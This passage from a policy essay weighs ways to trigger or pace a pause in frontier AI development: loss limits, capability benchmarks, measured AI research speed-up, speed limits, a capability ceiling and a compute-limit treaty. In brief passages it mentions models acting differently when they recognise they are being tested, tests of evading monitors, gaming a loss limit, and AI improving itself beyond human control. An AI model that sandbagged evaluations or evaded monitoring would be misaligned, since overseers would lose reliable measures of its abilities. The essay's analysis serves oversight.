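### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which he published Anthropic's loss curve and explained why loss alone makes a poor limit. The figures below compare OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. They come from Kaplan's post, as collected in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

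| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Most of the difference comes from reinforcement learning, which happens after the stage that loss measures. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. METR's time horizon for the company's models rose about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

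Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do, but not the most. A very low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is capable, but a higher loss doesn't show that it is harmless, so loss is more useful for starting a pause than for deciding that none is needed.

Kaplan and Lorica (2026) point out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a limit on loss would also lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. If a two-year limit held while algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the first company to train a new model afterwards could make a ninefold jump in efficiency. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call this an overhang in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They think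 today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

Comparing losses across companies is a smaller difficulty. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic divides words into more fragments than OpenAI does. If a model gives a word a 25% chance, its loss on that word is 1.39. If the word is split into two fragments and the model gives each a 50% chance, the loss per fragment is only 0.69, though the prediction is no better. Regulators could correct for this by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts.

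Cheating would be harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it gives every Z a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one, or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They aren't worried about not knowing which loss is dangerous, because they think companies could fix a flawed standard once they had one and that there are already reasons to slow down. If loss is the only limit, I think Kaplan's figures are a more serious problem than Larsen and colleagues do, but their argument for using it as one of several limits holds up.

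### Testing abilities directly

Kaplan would use three measurements instead: a capability index taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first two are closer to what people fear than loss or computation are, but they depend on good tests, which are getting scarce.

The newsletter Understanding AI uses MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to illustrate the usual life of a benchmark. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that knew all the right answers could not score much above 93%, and a pause set to begin at 95% would never have been triggered.

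Longer tasks have more room for improvement, but measurements of them are imprecise. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so if a treaty had set its trigger at 24 hours, nobody could have known whether the model had crossed it. At 3.6 months per doubling, that interval covers about 13 months of progress, which could be longer than the whole warning period. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in November, but they still say in the title of their update that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

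Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Pachocki expects them to get better at noticing when somebody is evaluating or training them. A low score, even on a well-designed test, would then be weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, notes that companies justify releasing models partly by arguing that the risk is below some level, which requires tests that the models fail. It suggests using unsolved research problems, which can't run out in the same way. But those mostly test mathematics and science, and a model's failure to solve a famous problem is very weak evidence that it couldn't run a cyberattack.

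### Measuring AI's share of AI research

A measured speed-up in AI research is the most direct trigger for a pause if the main fear is that AI will start improving itself without human control. It doesn't depend on another ability arriving first. But the warning may be short, because the process people want to prevent is already under way when the measurement rises.

The estimates are also too imprecise to support an enforceable threshold. METR put the acceleration at Anthropic at about twofold but wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. If governments had agreed to act at twofold, Anthropic could have argued that it was well below the threshold while its critics argued that it was well above.

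AI companies hold most of the evidence. METR could tell readers when a conclusion depended on redacted information, but Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. Kaplan and Amodei both want outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. That would make such a trigger more credible, provided the evaluators could report that a model had crossed the threshold without the company's permission.

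### Thresholds and speed limits

AI companies already use a form of capability trigger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how some developers specify dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training build biological weapons. To test for that ability, a company might ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare the two groups' success rates.

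Reaching one of these thresholds usually means adding safeguards, and doesn't have to stop development or even a release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it had rated the model's hacking ability as high. A company can therefore set thresholds low, because a false alarm does fairly little harm beyond paying for extra security and inconveniencing some customers. But the company has to have listed the right abilities and be able to detect them. If it misses one, a dangerous model goes into use without the safeguards it needs. One company's thresholds also don't restrict other companies.

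Amodei wants to slow development without stopping it. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Today's models are worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. His plan starts with embedded evaluators, which Anthropic has adopted, followed by limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" to his principles for legislation, though he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

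A speed limit on AI development doesn't require anyone to identify the last safe model, but someone still has to estimate roughly how far away the danger is. Suppose the necessary safety work takes eighteen months. Halving the pace of development would leave enough time if AI would otherwise become dangerous in a year, but not if it would become dangerous in six months.

One of Amodei's proposals is that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier-advancing model for their own AI research. Suppose each model takes four months of research using the previous model, and the wait is two months. A new model then arrives every six months instead of every four. If AI cuts the research to one month, the same wait stretches the interval from one month to three. The wait therefore slows development proportionally more as research gets faster, as a speed limit should, though companies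 could keep using their older models for research during the wait.

Unnecessary pacing delays some useful products, but if pacing is too weak, AI becomes dangerous only slightly later, with the safety work still unfinished. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, a real but short concession. Karpf objects that the head of a company that is winning the race, and was then preparing to sell shares to the public, shouldn't be deciding how fast the race goes.

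### Stopping at a ceiling, or well before it

*AI 2040: Plan A* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments let AI advance to roughly the level of top human experts and then hold it there, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

This plan gives people the benefits of very capable AI and gives safety researchers advanced systems to study. But it requires governments to recognise when AI reaches the ceiling, which is difficult if AI passes the best mathematicians years before it can run an office. Governments must also be right that AI at that level is controllable. An AI as good as top experts at everything, including AI research, could help anyone who wanted to break the agreement. If the ceiling is slightly too high, governments may not get a chance to lower it. The timing has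 already become harder, since the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

Readers of the announcement disagreed most about algorithms. In the scenario, governments suppress algorithmic progress and most improvement comes from more chips, which are easier to count than ideas. One critic thought researchers would still find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted penalties for spreading such knowledge. Another reader asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments had the method, since each could run it in secret and the agreement would depend on both being too frightened to try. Kokotajlo objected that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

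Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for MIRI that avoids having to spot a ceiling. It would halt progress before anyone builds AGI that could automate AI research. The limits are on training computation:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
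| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Unrestricted |

The upper limit is low even by the standards of 2025, when training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues chose it because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Under their proposal, people could keep using existing AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate and monitor AI chips and ban research that advances towards superintelligence.

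The research ban is essential because, if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, developers at the 10²⁴ limit could match in about four years what 10²⁶ operations achieve today. With the ban in place, the treaty depends very little on forecasting dates or the order of capabilities, but it does depend on today's models being safe enough to keep and on the ban being enforceable. Chips are much easier to monitor than researchers' ideas. Scher and colleagues expect the treaty to work if countries adopt it now, but warn that further advances could undermine it.

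If they are wrong about the danger, a halt could do enormous harm, because it might last for decades. They acknowledge that it would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, imposing losses on industry and creating some risk of authoritarian abuse. They estimate that a halt by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years.

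They also admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and propose building up to it in stages. Some of that work would be useful under any of these plans. If governments already knew where the chips were and had practised monitoring them, a pause could start sooner after a trigger was met, so the trigger wouldn't need to give as much warning.
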